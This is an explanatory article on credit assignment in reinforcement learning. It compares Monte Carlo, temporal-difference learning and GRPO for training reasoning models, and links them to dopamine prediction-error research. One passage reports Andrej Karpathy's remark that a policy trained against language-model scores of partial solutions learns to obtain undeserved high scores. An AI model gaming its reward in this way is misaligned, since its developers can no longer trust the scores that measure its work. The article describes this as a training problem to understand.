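# Credit assignment in brains and reasoning models: outcome rewards, temporal-difference learning and process reward models

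## What is credit assignment, and how can a learner do it?

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier actions or events a learner should strengthen, and which it should weaken, given a later outcome. For example, a rat in a maze might make six turns before reaching food. Some of the turns brought it closer and one may have been a detour, but the food comes only at the end and doesn't show which turns helped. A language model can face the same problem on a larger scale. It might write a 5,000-token solution to a mathematics problem (a token is a word or a piece of one), after which a checking program marks the final answer correct. That single mark is the only feedback on 5,000 separate choices, which may include a clever substitution and a page of algebra that led nowhere.

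Psychologists and computer scientists have different names for the problem. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) treats the "distal reward problem" from Clark Hull's 1943 work on behaviour and the "credit assignment problem" that Marvin Minsky raised for machines in 1961 as one issue, the long delay between an action and its effect on reward. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defines the task as learning from limited experience how much an action influences an outcome. It points out that feedback on most decisions not only comes late but also reveals little about its causes, so a lucky success looks much like an earned one. The survey covers temporal credit assignment, which means working out which moment in a sequence mattered. A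 learner with many adjustable parts, such as a neural network, also has to solve structural credit assignment, which means working out which parameter to adjust.

The main concepts for studying credit assignment come from reinforcement learning, the study of how a learner can improve from rewards and penalties. In the Communications of the ACM interview *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who shared the 2024 Turing Award, explain that this feedback lets a learner find out how well it did, but not what it should have done. Reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate work before they answer, mostly learn from one score for the whole response, while the leading account of the chemical messenger dopamine holds that brains revise a prediction of reward from moment to moment.

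### Policies, values and advantages

A trajectory is one complete run of states and actions, such as one trip through the maze. For the rat, a state is roughly a place. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines states and actions for language models. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the old one with that token added. The text before the final answer is the reasoning trace. Reward is typically zero at every token except the last, where the model receives an outcome reward, a single score for the whole trajectory.

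The policy is the learner's rule for choosing actions. In a language model, it is the set of probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens. The return is the total reward from some point to the end of the trajectory. A learner may discount later rewards by multiplying them by a number γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its full amount. Schulman and colleagues treat rewards much more than 1/(1 − γ) steps away as effectively ignored, so a γ of 0.99 covers rewards up to about a hundred steps away. In the 5,000-token solution, even a γ of 0.999 would leave the first token with less than 1% of the final reward. Yang and colleagues report that language-model training commonly sets γ to 1, which means no discounting. This is safe because every response has a finite length.

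A value function predicts the return from a given point, assuming the learner carries on with its present policy. That assumption matters. The same junction is worth more to a rat that knows the rest of the way than to one that wanders. When a trainer uses a learned value function to guide changes to a policy, it goes by the name of critic. The advantage of an action is how much better it turns out than the average action from the same point, or in symbols

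A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where V(s) is the value of the state and Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a there. Methods that adjust a policy directly make actions with positive advantage more likely and actions with negative advantage less likely.

Pignatelli and colleagues use a toy problem in which the first action alone determines the outcome. In a maze version of this problem, a rat turns left or right at random at the entrance. Turning left always leads to food (reward 1), whichever way the rat goes at three later junctions, and turning right never does. The value at the entrance is 0.5. Turning left has an expected return of 1, so its advantage is +0.5. At the three later junctions the value is already 1 and no choice can change it, so every choice has an advantage of 0. A learner with the true advantages would strengthen only the first turn. A learner that strengthened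 every choice in a successful run would also reinforce three arbitrary turns, and it would need many runs for the effects of those turns to average out.

The learner has to estimate the true advantages, and how well it assigns credit depends on how it estimates them.

### Learning from the end, or from the next prediction

The simplest way to learn a value is to wait. Monte Carlo credit uses the reward that the learner actually obtained by the end of the trajectory. It compares that return, G, with what the learner predicted at each state along the way, and moves each prediction some fraction α (the learning rate) of the distance:

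V(s) ← V(s) + α [G − V(s)]

A learner can assign credit before the final outcome is known by moving each prediction toward the next one. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) introduced this method with the example of a weather forecaster who estimates each day the chance of rain on Saturday. Suppose the forecast is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. A conventional learner waits until Saturday and then corrects both forecasts. A temporal-difference (TD) learner uses Tuesday's forecast, which is better informed, to raise its estimate for days like Monday right away. Using a later prediction in place of the final outcome is called bootstrapping.

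Larger programs had used the idea for decades before Sutton's 1988 article. Sutton credits Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which adjusted its evaluation of one position according to its evaluation of the next, and lists several other systems, including one of his own. The 1988 article studied prediction separately from such programs and proved that the simplest version of the method converges, on average, to the right answers in a limited class of problems. Until then, he wrote, nobody had proved any such method stable. In the ACM interview, Barto traces the approach to animal learning theory, in which "predictors of reward act as reward themselves".

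At the centre of the method is the TD error:

δₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Here rₜ₊₁ is the reward that arrives as the learner leaves state sₜ. V(sₜ₊₁) is the learner's prediction, from the new state, of all the reward still to come, and γ discounts that prediction by one step. Together, the reward and the discounted prediction form a revised estimate of the old state's value. V(sₜ) is the original estimate. A positive δ means that things have turned out, or have begun to look, better than the learner had predicted. The value at the end of a trajectory is zero because there is no more reward to predict. The one-step method, TD(0), adds α times δₜ to V(sₜ) and leaves the values of all other states unchanged.

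An eligibility trace lets a TD error update the value estimates of earlier states as well as the latest one. It is a temporary record of how recently the learner visited each state. In the standard form, a state's trace goes up by 1 on each visit and then shrinks by a factor of γλ at every step, where λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1. When a TD error occurs, the learner adjusts each state's value estimate in proportion to its remaining trace. This method is TD(λ), also from Sutton's article. Sutton chose exponential decay partly for convenience, because the learner can update one running number per parameter instead of storing the whole past. When λ is 0, each error changes only the latest state's estimate, while setting λ to 1 and holding all updates until the end of the episode gives exactly the Monte Carlo result. Neuroscientists have looked for a physical counterpart to the trace at the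 synapse.

### Four states, worked by hand

In a simple example, a learner always passes through four states, A, B, C and D, in that order, and receives a reward of 1 on leaving D. Rewards are not discounted, the learning rate is 0.5, and the estimated value of every state starts at 0. The correct value of every state is 1, since the reward always comes.

The return from each of the four states is 1, so after one episode Monte Carlo credit assignment moves all four predictions from 0 to 0.5, halfway to that return.

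TD(0), by contrast, changes only the value of D in the first episode. Moving from A to B brings no reward, and both states have a value of 0, so the TD error is 0 + 0 − 0 = 0. The same holds from B to C and from C to D. Leaving D brings a reward of 1, so the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the value of D rises to 0.5. In the second episode, the step from C to D produces an error of 0.5, because the value of D is now 0.5 and the value of C is still 0. The value of C rises to 0.25. Leaving D produces another error of 0.5, which raises the value of D to 0.75. The value of A does not change until the fourth episode.

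With TD(λ) and λ = 0.9, the first episode also produces only one error, an error of 1 at the end. By then the traces are 1 for D, 0.9 for C, 0.81 for B and 0.729 for A. Each state's new value is half its trace.

| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, after episode 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| TD(0), after episode 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| TD(0), after episode 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
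| TD(0), after episode 4 | 0.063 | 0.313 | 0.688 | 0.938 |
| TD(λ = 0.9), after episode 1 | 0.365 | 0.405 | 0.45 | 0.5 |

If the row had 5,000 states, TD(0) would need 5,000 episodes to change the first state's value. To speed this up, Sutton suggested working backwards through a finished sequence. The learner first updates D's value to 0.5, then moves C's value toward D's new value, and so on, so a single pass carries some credit back to A. The learner must then wait until the sequence ends before updating, which matters for an animal in a maze but hardly matters for a trainer who has stored the complete trajectory.

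### The same errors, sent to different places

The three methods look more different than they are. Write out the four TD errors for any set of predictions, with no discounting:

[V(B) − V(A)] + [V(C) − V(B)] + [V(D) − V(C)] + [1 − V(D)] = 1 − V(A)

Everything in the middle cancels. The TD errors along a trajectory add up to the final reward minus the first prediction, which is also the Monte Carlo error for the first state. The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* gives the general version, in which each later error shrinks by γ per step, and adds a caveat: the identity is exact only if the predictions stay fixed during the episode, and approximate otherwise. (In the four-state row it is exact even so, because no state comes round twice and each has its own entry.)

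The methods differ in how they assign the total surprise to states. TD(0) divides it among the states, giving each only the error that arose on leaving it. Monte Carlo gives each state the sum of all the errors from that point on, so a surprise at the end counts in full for every earlier state. TD(λ) lies between the two and passes each error back to earlier states in shrinking amounts.

The same chapter gives an example in which the forecasts rise and fall. A driver leaves the office expecting to be home in 30 minutes. The driver raises the forecast for the whole trip to 40 minutes on reaching the car in the rain, lowers it to 35 after a quick run on the highway, raises it to 40 behind a slow truck, and raises it again on the home street to 43, which proves right. The "reward" here is elapsed time. Each Monte Carlo error is the actual 43 minutes minus a forecast, which gives 13, 3, 8, 3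 and 0. Each TD error is the next forecast minus the current one, which gives 10, −5, 5, 3 and 0. The TD errors add up to 13, the error in the first forecast.

When the driver reached the car, the forecast of 40 minutes was three minutes too low by the Monte Carlo method but five minutes too high by TD, because the highway then went well and the driver had not yet met the truck. The better correction depends on whether the truck was bad luck or something that anyone leaving at that hour should expect, which the driver can't know from one trip.

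### Noise and bias

The four-state row makes Monte Carlo look better than it is because nothing in it is random. Sutton gave an example that involves chance. A player reaches a position never seen before, which leads to a position known from long experience to lose 90% of the time, and then wins anyway. Monte Carlo associates the new position with winning, because that is the only result that has followed it. TD treats it as a probable loss, because it led to the bad position. If the 90% figure is accurate, the TD estimate is better because it excludes the luck that came afterwards.

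Sutton also tested the methods on a random walk. The walker starts in the middle of a row and steps left or right with equal probability until it falls off one end, and the learner has to predict, from each of five positions, the probability of finishing on the right. Sutton made 100 training sets of ten walks and tried seven settings of λ. When a learner went over each set repeatedly until its predictions settled, λ = 0 gave the smallest error and λ = 1, which is Monte Carlo, gave the largest. With one pass through the data, λ = 1 was again the worst, but the best setting was near 0.3 because of the slow spread described above. Monte Carlo did worst because it fits the outcomes in the training set as closely as possible, including the variation due to chance. The problem was tiny and each position had its own adjustable number, so the predictions could become exactly right, which isn't guaranteed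 for a critic that has to judge mathematical prose.

Bootstrapping fails when the predictions are wrong. In Sutton's counterexample, the player usually loses from the bad position but always wins after reaching it from the new one. A TD learner that treats all visits to the bad position alike will undervalue the new position. A language model is partly protected from this error because its state contains the whole text so far, but its critic can still estimate the value of that text incorrectly.

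Suppose a critic estimates that a half-finished solution has a 0.4 chance of success. The model then writes a confident sentence that adds nothing, and the critic raises its estimate to 0.7 because of the tone. The final answer is wrong, so the reward is 0. The TD errors are +0.3 and −0.7, and their sum of −0.4 correctly equals the reward minus the first estimate. But under one-step credit, the empty sentence gets positive credit, and whatever came after it gets more than its share of the blame. Further training of the critic would reduce this error if the critic can learn to distinguish a confident tone from real progress.

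In statistical terms Monte Carlo credit has high variance and bootstrapped credit has bias. Schulman and colleagues explain that the variance grows with the length of the trajectory, since the return mixes the effect of one action with the effects of all the others. More samples cure that. Bias they consider more harmful, because with unlimited data it can still lead a learner to a poor policy or keep it from settling at all. Their estimator of the advantage lets the trainer choose a point in between:

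Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ) δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

With λ = 1 and no discounting, Schulman's estimator is the actual return minus the critic's prediction, and it is unbiased however bad the critic is. With λ = 0 it is the TD error, which is unbiased only if the critic is right. An n-step estimate adds up n real rewards and uses the critic's prediction for the rest. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, derives Schulman's estimator as a weighted average of these n-step estimates. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists λ = 0.95 as a common choice, which is close to the Monte Carlo end (λ = 1), and notes that bias and variance depend on the critic's quality and the trajectory's length, among other things.

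### When feedback arrives, and how far it spreads

When feedback arrives and how the learner distributes it are separate choices, though discussions of credit often conflate them. If a teacher marks only the final answer, the learner can still divide that mark unevenly by using a critic that predicts the mark after each line, giving more credit to lines where the prediction rose than to lines where it fell. A learner whose teacher marks every line can also add up the marks and apply the total equally to every token, which discards most of the detail in the feedback.

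A bootstrapping learner can produce a learning signal before any outcome arrives. In the textbook chapter's example, a driver leaves the office expecting a 30-minute trip. After 25 minutes the driver is stuck in a jam and expects another 25, and can correct the original forecast immediately, without waiting to arrive. The quality of this early signal depends on what the learner has learned from past outcomes. In the first episode of the four-state row, every prediction is 0, so there is no TD error until the reward arrives.

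Most training of reasoning models gives feedback late and spreads it evenly across the response. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, describes the common practice, used in group-based policy gradients, of giving every token in a response the same advantage. Zhang calls this crude but workable for shorter trajectories, but trajectories are often long. Responses to school-level problems run to about 500 tokens, while DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, averages about 23,000 on the problems of AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. When a model acts as an agent over dozens of turns, a wrong move at turn three and the many correct moves after it all receive the same penalty. Yang and colleagues find that nearly all methods in the research literature use Monte Carlo credit and that bootstrapping remains largely unexplored.

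## How does a reward for the final answer reach each token of a reasoning trace?

Developers usually train reasoning models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A reward is verifiable if a program can check the result, for instance by comparing a final answer with the known one or by running tests on a piece of code. The program gives 1 for a correct result and 0 for an incorrect one. One round of training goes like this:

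1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, sampling each token at random from its own probabilities.
2. The checking program marks each finished answer.
3. The trainer compares each mark with the marks of the other answers, which gives every answer an advantage.
4. For each token, the trainer computes the change in the model's parameters that would make the token more likely in its place, and multiplies that change by the answer's advantage.

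The change in step 4 is the gradient of the token's log-probability. Suppose the model gave a token a probability of 0.1 and then sampled it. With an advantage of 1, the update raises that token's score by 0.9 times the learning rate and lowers the other tokens' scores by the same total amount. If the token had a probability of 0.99, the factor is only 0.01, so training barely changes the scores when the model was already nearly certain of the token. A negative advantage reverses the signs.

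### The two formulas

The rule is much older than language models. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, proposed it for networks of randomly firing units that all receive the same reward signal. In the version for sequences, each weight keeps a running sum of its gradients and changes only when the reward arrives at the end. Williams named the method REINFORCE. For a language model it reads

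Δθ = α (R − b) Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

where θ stands for the model's parameters, α for the learning rate, π for the policy, x for the problem and yₜ for the token at position t. R is the reward, and b is a baseline, a number that represents ordinary performance. Williams proved that the average update follows the gradient of expected reward. He also reported that the sequence version was especially slow, and thought this unsurprising in a method that spreads credit or blame uniformly over all past times.

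A critic could supply the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), did without one. A critic is typically another network about as large as the policy, and a reward that comes only at the last token makes it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token. GRPO takes the baseline from the other answers in the group of G:

Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁…R_G)) / std(R₁…R_G)

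Every token of answer i gets this same Âᵢ. The trainer then adjusts the model to increase

(1/G) Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ min[ρᵢₜ Âᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Âᵢ] − β KL

Here |yᵢ| is the number of tokens in the answer, and ρᵢₜ is a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the model sampled it. The clip removes any gain in the objective from moving ρ far from 1, and the KL term penalizes drift from a reference model. On the first update after sampling, ρ is 1 for every token. Apart from the penalty, the formula is then REINFORCE with two extra divisions, by the group's standard deviation and by the answer's length.

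### Eight answers, two of them correct

If a group of eight answers has marks of 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25. The standard deviation for k correct answers out of G is √(k(G − k))/G (Bay and Yearick, 2026, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*), which here is √12/8, or 0.433. A correct answer therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and a wrong answer has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58.

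Every token in the two correct answers gets +1.73, including any page of algebra that led nowhere before a fresh start. The tokens in the six wrong answers each get −0.58, even those in a correct derivation before the mistake.

If all eight answers had been wrong, or all eight right, every advantage would have been 0 and the model would have learned nothing from the problem. Bay and Yearick calculated from the recorded success rates of 215,608 mathematics problems that this would happen in 44% of groups of eight. The share is higher on hard problems. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *InT*, found no correct answer in more than 80% of groups at the start of training on Olympiad-level problems. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question, which makes it rarer for a group to be all right or all wrong.

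### Does this reward everything equally?

In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy complained that in a successful attempt "every single token gets upweighted", including tokens from wrong turns. He called this "sucking supervision through a straw". Yang, Bai and colleagues point out that sound steps are likewise penalized for a later mistake. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states as a theorem that GRPO distinguishes between answers when assigning credit, but not between the tokens within an answer.

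All of this holds for a single group but not for the average over many groups, because the model samples its tokens at random and a bad step appears in failures more often than in successes.

If the model takes a wrong turn at one point in the problem in half its attempts, and succeeds in 10% of those attempts and 40% of the others, its overall success rate is 25%. Under the plain rule with a baseline of 0.25, one in ten of the answers with the wrong turn gets +0.75 and the other nine get −0.25, for an average of −0.15. This equals the true advantage of the wrong turn, which is its success rate minus the average success rate from that point, or 0.10 − 0.25. The wrong turn sometimes gets a reward, but on balance training makes it less likely.

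The general argument rests on the fact that the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1. Raising one lowers others, so if every possible token got the same credit, the pushes would cancel exactly on average:

Σᵥ π(v) ∇ log π(v) = Σᵥ ∇π(v) = ∇1 = 0

Anything that doesn't depend on the choice of token therefore drops out, including the difficulty of the problem, the quality of the text so far and the baseline itself. Luck in later tokens averages away too. What remains is the difference the token makes to the chance of success. The baseline doesn't even need a group. *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* (2026) shows that one trace gives an unbiased estimate if the trainer fixes the baseline beforehand. (A group mean includes the answer's own mark, which shrinks the update by a factor of 7/8 in a group of eight and otherwise changes nothing.)

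However, the true advantage is relative to what the model already does. If the model takes a certain detour in every answer, there are no answers without the detour to compare against. If it always recovers from the detour, the advantage is zero, so useless text can remain after training.

### How an irrelevant phrase gets pushed up

Assigning credit correctly on average helps little if the average takes a very long time to emerge. Suppose the model writes "Let me think" at one point in the same problem half the time, and the phrase has no effect on success. If four of the eight answers contain the phrase and two of the eight are correct, chance alone determines how many of the correct answers contain it.

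| Correct answers with the phrase | Probability | Sum of advantages on the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21% | +2.31 |
| 1 | 57% | 0 |
| 0 | 21% | −2.31 |

The average is zero, as it should be. But by chance, the phrase's total in about one group in five is 2 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58 = +2.31, and the update makes it more likely. Bay and Yearick prove that a group's update equals its standard deviation times the difference between the average gradients of the correct and wrong answers. By that formula, the phrase gets a large push, two thirds of what it would get if it appeared in both correct answers and none of the wrong ones.

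The problem is worse for long answers because they diverge within a few words. Most phrases then occur in a context that no other answer in the group shares, and a phrase that contributes nothing to a correct answer still gets +1.73. This credit has to average out across many problems, through the parameters that affect the phrase wherever it occurs.

### Why length makes it noisier

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *OPPO*, define a token's ideal credit as the change it makes in the probability of success, which is the TD error of a perfectly accurate critic. They describe GRPO as spreading the total of these errors uniformly over the tokens. In the plain policy gradient, however, each token receives the whole outcome rather than a share of it, so its update combines its own contribution with those of all the other tokens. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment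 in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) splits the update into these two parts and treats the other tokens' contributions as noise.

A token's effect on the chance of success can't be predicted from the text before it, so the variances of these effects add up to the variance of the outcome. With a 25% success rate, the outcome has a standard deviation of 0.433. If T tokens mattered equally, each one's true effect would typically be 0.433/√T, but the credit it receives would still vary by 0.433. The noise in its credit would then be √T times the signal, and a trainer would need to average roughly T samples of each choice to make the noise as small as the signal.

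Zhang puts traces for hard competition mathematics at 10,000 to more than 30,000 tokens, and agent runs at 100,000 to more than 500,000 tokens over 10 to 100 or more turns. In one setup on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per run.

| Task | Tokens | Noise relative to signal |
|---|---|---|
| School-level mathematics problem | 500 | 22 |
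| DeepSeek-R1 on AIME 2025 | 23,000 | 152 |
| Software agent on SWE-bench | 131,000 | 362 |
| Very long agent run | 500,000 | 707 |

These ratios are rough, and they are too high for the tokens that matter most. Usually a few tokens decide the outcome. If 20 tokens alone decided it, the ratio for each of them would be only about 4.5, however long the trace, and all the other tokens would get only noise. An agent's token count may also include tool output, which the model didn't choose.

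Credit assignment is noisiest for failed attempts. Yang, Bai and colleagues cite earlier findings that these attempts run 10,000 to 15,000 tokens longer than successful ones. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to look for the first error in each failed trace, and more than 60% of those errors came after the 50th step. In most failures, then, at least 50 correct steps received the same penalty as the mistake.

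### Length normalisation

Some common settings also bias the update, and using more samples doesn't remove this bias. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) traced two biases to the two divisions in GRPO. Their version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), removes both divisions.

Because of the division by length, each token in a wrong answer of 500 tokens gets −0.58/500, while each token in a wrong answer of 5,000 tokens gets a tenth of that. Training therefore favours longer wrong answers and shorter correct ones. Liu and colleagues also found division by response length in all five of the open-source implementations they checked of PPO, an older method that uses a critic, although the PPO formula doesn't include it.

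To test the correction, they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on competition mathematics with each method. Answers grew longer under both methods as rewards rose, and kept growing under GRPO even when rewards were rising more slowly. Answer length levelled off under Dr. GRPO, and wrong answers on five benchmarks were much shorter than under GRPO, with no loss of accuracy.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the same bias may have contributed to the famous growth in the answers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone. It can hardly be the whole explanation. By their own count, correct answers grew from an average of 621 characters in the base model to 4,965 in R1-Zero, and wrong ones from 1,039 to 8,206. Both grew about eightfold, although the bias should have favoured shorter correct answers. (It could still have lengthened them indirectly, since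 a habit the model picks up in failures can spread to successes.)

Researchers disagree about what to use instead. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, divides by the total number of tokens in the group. *EviRover* (2026) objects that this gives long agent runs too much influence, and argues for averaging within each run, as GRPO does. But the policy gradient sums over all the choices the model made, so longer runs have a reason to count for more, since they contain more choices. The objection is better understood as one about noise. *VL Norm* (2025) finds that the length divisions in GRPO and DAPO both bias the gradient, while the constant divisor in Dr. GRPO leaves it unbiased but with high variance.

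### Standard deviation and clipping

Dividing by the standard deviation gives larger advantages on problems that are very easy or very hard for the model. If one answer in eight is correct, it gets an advantage of +2.65, but if four are correct, each gets +1. Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias.

The bias is milder than those figures suggest. Bay and Yearick show that evenly split groups produce the largest updates with or without the division. Under GRPO, a group with one correct answer in eight has 66% of the influence of a group with four, compared with 44% without the division. The division does not change the direction of each group's update, so it affects how much the model learns from each problem but not which tokens within an answer get credit. It may even help on hard problems. In a simulation with 6,000 artificial problems and no language model, Bay and Yearick found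 that GRPO improved success on the hardest problems while Dr. GRPO stalled there.

Clipping matters only when the trainer makes several updates from the same batch of answers. *DeepSeekMath* made one update per batch, so clipping had no effect. With more updates and ε at 0.2, a token that had a probability of 0.5 stops receiving positive credit once it reaches 0.6, and a token that had a probability of 0.01 stops at 0.012. Clipping makes training more stable but biases it against rare, valuable steps, which gain very little probability from each batch.

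The ratio ρ corrects for the change in a token's probability since sampling, but not for the change in the probability of the text before it. *Clip Your Sequences Fairly* (2025) argues that this is a mistake when all tokens share one advantage, and proposes a single ratio for the whole answer. The method still clips this ratio because the ratio varies greatly.

### What laboratories have disclosed

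Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a shift among leading developers from ever more pre-training on text to large amounts of reinforcement learning afterwards. Few have published how they score the results. DeepSeek, the clearest exception, trained R1, released in January 2025, using GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards on mathematical problems. Zhang counts OpenAI's o1 as another model trained on outcome rewards.

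Karpathy told Patel that many laboratories were trying to score partial solutions with language models, but that a policy trained for long against these scores learns to get undeserved high ones. He also cautioned that the laboratories are fairly closed and that outsiders can't know what they do now. In open research, spreading the reward evenly across tokens was still the norm in 2026. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *RREDCoT*, call GRPO the most popular choice for this kind of training. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) presents learning a value for every token as the finer-grained alternative.

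## Does midbrain dopamine carry a bootstrapped prediction error?

Most reasoning models learn from one score that arrives at the end. According to the leading account of dopamine, animals can also learn from a rise in predicted reward before any reward comes, because a small population of midbrain neurons broadcasts a TD error from moment to moment. Most of these neurons lie in the ventral tegmental area (VTA) and the neighbouring substantia nigra. Their axons run to the striatum, which helps animals learn and select actions. Most of the experiments described here measured dopamine in the lower part of the striatum, the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens.

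The account combines two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that dopamine rises when the prediction of future reward rises, and falls when the prediction falls. The second is that this change in a later prediction updates the earlier ones. Only the second claim involves bootstrapping, because an animal could learn all its predictions by waiting for actual rewards, as in Monte Carlo credit assignment, and still have neurons that fire whenever a prediction changes.

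### From the juice to the light

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, matched the TD algorithm to recordings from single dopamine neurons in alert monkeys. In one task, a monkey received a drop of fruit juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, they fired at the light instead and no longer responded to the juice. When the juice did not arrive, their firing fell well below its resting rate at the moment it was due, more than a second after the light, even though no external cue marked that moment.

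A TD learner produces the same pattern. Unexpected juice is a reward without a prediction, so the error is positive. Once the monkey has learned the task, the light raises the predicted future reward at a time the monkey couldn't foresee, so the error is again positive. When the juice arrives on time, the reward offsets the drop in predicted future reward, and the error is zero. If the juice doesn't come, the prediction still drops but no reward offsets it, so the error is negative.

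To make the timing work, Schultz and colleagues had to assume that the brain treats the light as a chain of separate states, one for each moment since it came on, each with its own adjustable prediction. They admitted that almost nothing was known about how the brain could do this. Much of the later dispute is about this chain. They also predicted from the model that, after training with several cues in a row, the burst should move to the earliest reliable cue, and leaving out a cue in the middle should make firing dip.

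### Two learners with the same final pattern

The four-state row from the first section shows why we can't tell from these recordings whether the brain bootstraps. Suppose two learners each enter state A at an unpredictable time, so their prediction just before A is always 0. The light is similarly unpredictable for the monkey. As before, the learning rate is 0.5 and leaving D brings a reward of 1. One learner updates its predictions by Monte Carlo credit and the other by TD(0), but both emit a signal equal to the change in prediction plus any reward.

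| Learner | Episode | Entering A | A to B | B to C | C to D | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Monte Carlo | 5 | 0.94 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |
| TD(0) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TD(0) | 5 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| TD(0) | 9 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

After enough episodes, the Monte Carlo and TD(0) learners both produce a signal of 1 on entering A, the cue, and 0 everywhere else. If the reward is then omitted, both produce −1 at the end. Comparing neurons before and after training therefore cannot distinguish the two learners, which differ only during training. In the Monte Carlo learner, the signal grows at the cue as it shrinks at the reward, and no signal ever appears in between. In TD(0), the signal moves backwards from the reward to the cue through the states in between.

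Recordings from rats, published in 2005, looked more like the Monte Carlo rows. The researchers recorded single dopamine neurons as rats first learned that a tone predicted sweetened water. Of the 11 neurons tested during learning, 8 began responding to the tone within a few trials. This response appeared at its final delay, about 74 milliseconds after the tone began, rather than moving there gradually from the time of the reward. The neurons kept responding to the water long after they had begun responding to the tone. A TD model with λ at 0 couldn't reproduce this, but one with λ at 0.9 and a very small learning rate could, because its long eligibility traces carry each error straight back to the cue. The recordings also didn't support the prediction about the middle cue. Firing showed no reliable dip when the researchers left out the second of two tones, although it did dip when they left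 out the water.

A λ of 0.9 still involves some bootstrapping, but a learner with a λ of 1, which involves none, would also show a cue response that never drifts. The data were therefore compatible with a TD error but did not provide evidence for bootstrapping.

### A response that creeps backwards

Amo, Yamanaka and colleagues (2020), in *A gradual backward shift of dopamine responses during associative learning*, looked for the missing backward shift in the dopamine response. They gave seven untrained mice an odour for one second, then water two seconds after the odour ended. This wait was longer than in their earlier work, to leave room for a shift. They measured dopamine in the ventral striatum with a fluorescent sensor and an optical fibre.

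Early in training, dopamine was highest late in the wait. Over many trials, the peak moved towards the odour in every mouse, by about 4 milliseconds per trial on average. Experienced mice showed the same movement, but faster, when a familiar odour that had predicted nothing began to predict water. Licking didn't explain the movement, since the first lick came about 0.4 seconds after the dopamine peak on average and its timing showed no consistent shift.

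Amo and colleagues then simulated both kinds of learner and blurred the results as a slow fluorescent sensor would. Monte Carlo updates gave no moving peak, with or without the blur. TD(λ) gave a very small bump that moved backwards. The blur made this bump easier to see, which may be why recordings of individual spikes had missed it. Training history could also matter, because an animal that has learned many such tasks may infer immediately that a new cue predicts water. The prediction would then jump to the cue without moving through the delay between cue and water.

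These explanations are reasonable, but they make the test one-sided. A shift is evidence for bootstrapping, but the absence of one isn't evidence against it, because some version of TD learning is compatible with that result. The shift is also only a correlation. It is consistent with each moment's prediction training the one before, but nobody in this experiment intervened on any step of that process.

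### Silencing dopamine at a learned cue

Researchers can use second-order conditioning to test for bootstrapping by interfering with the dopamine signal. An animal first learns that cue A predicts food. The experimenter then presents a new cue, C, just before A, and gives no food. The animal still learns to respond to C. Pure Monte Carlo credit assignment can't explain this, because no reward ever follows C. Bootstrapping can, because the start of A raises the predicted reward, and C gets credit for that rise.

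An experiment published in 2020 tested whether the burst of dopamine at the start of A causes this learning. Sixteen rats carried a light-sensitive protein in their dopamine neurons, so a laser could silence them. Cue A was a visual signal that had predicted food, and C and D were new sounds. When A followed C, the laser came on half a second before A and stayed on for 2.5 seconds. When A followed D, the same pulse came two to three minutes later, when it should not affect learning. In a later test with the sounds alone, the rats spent less time at the food port during C than during D. The difference was modest (an effect size of 0.34), but a separate group of rats showed it too, and rats without the protein responded strongly to both sounds.

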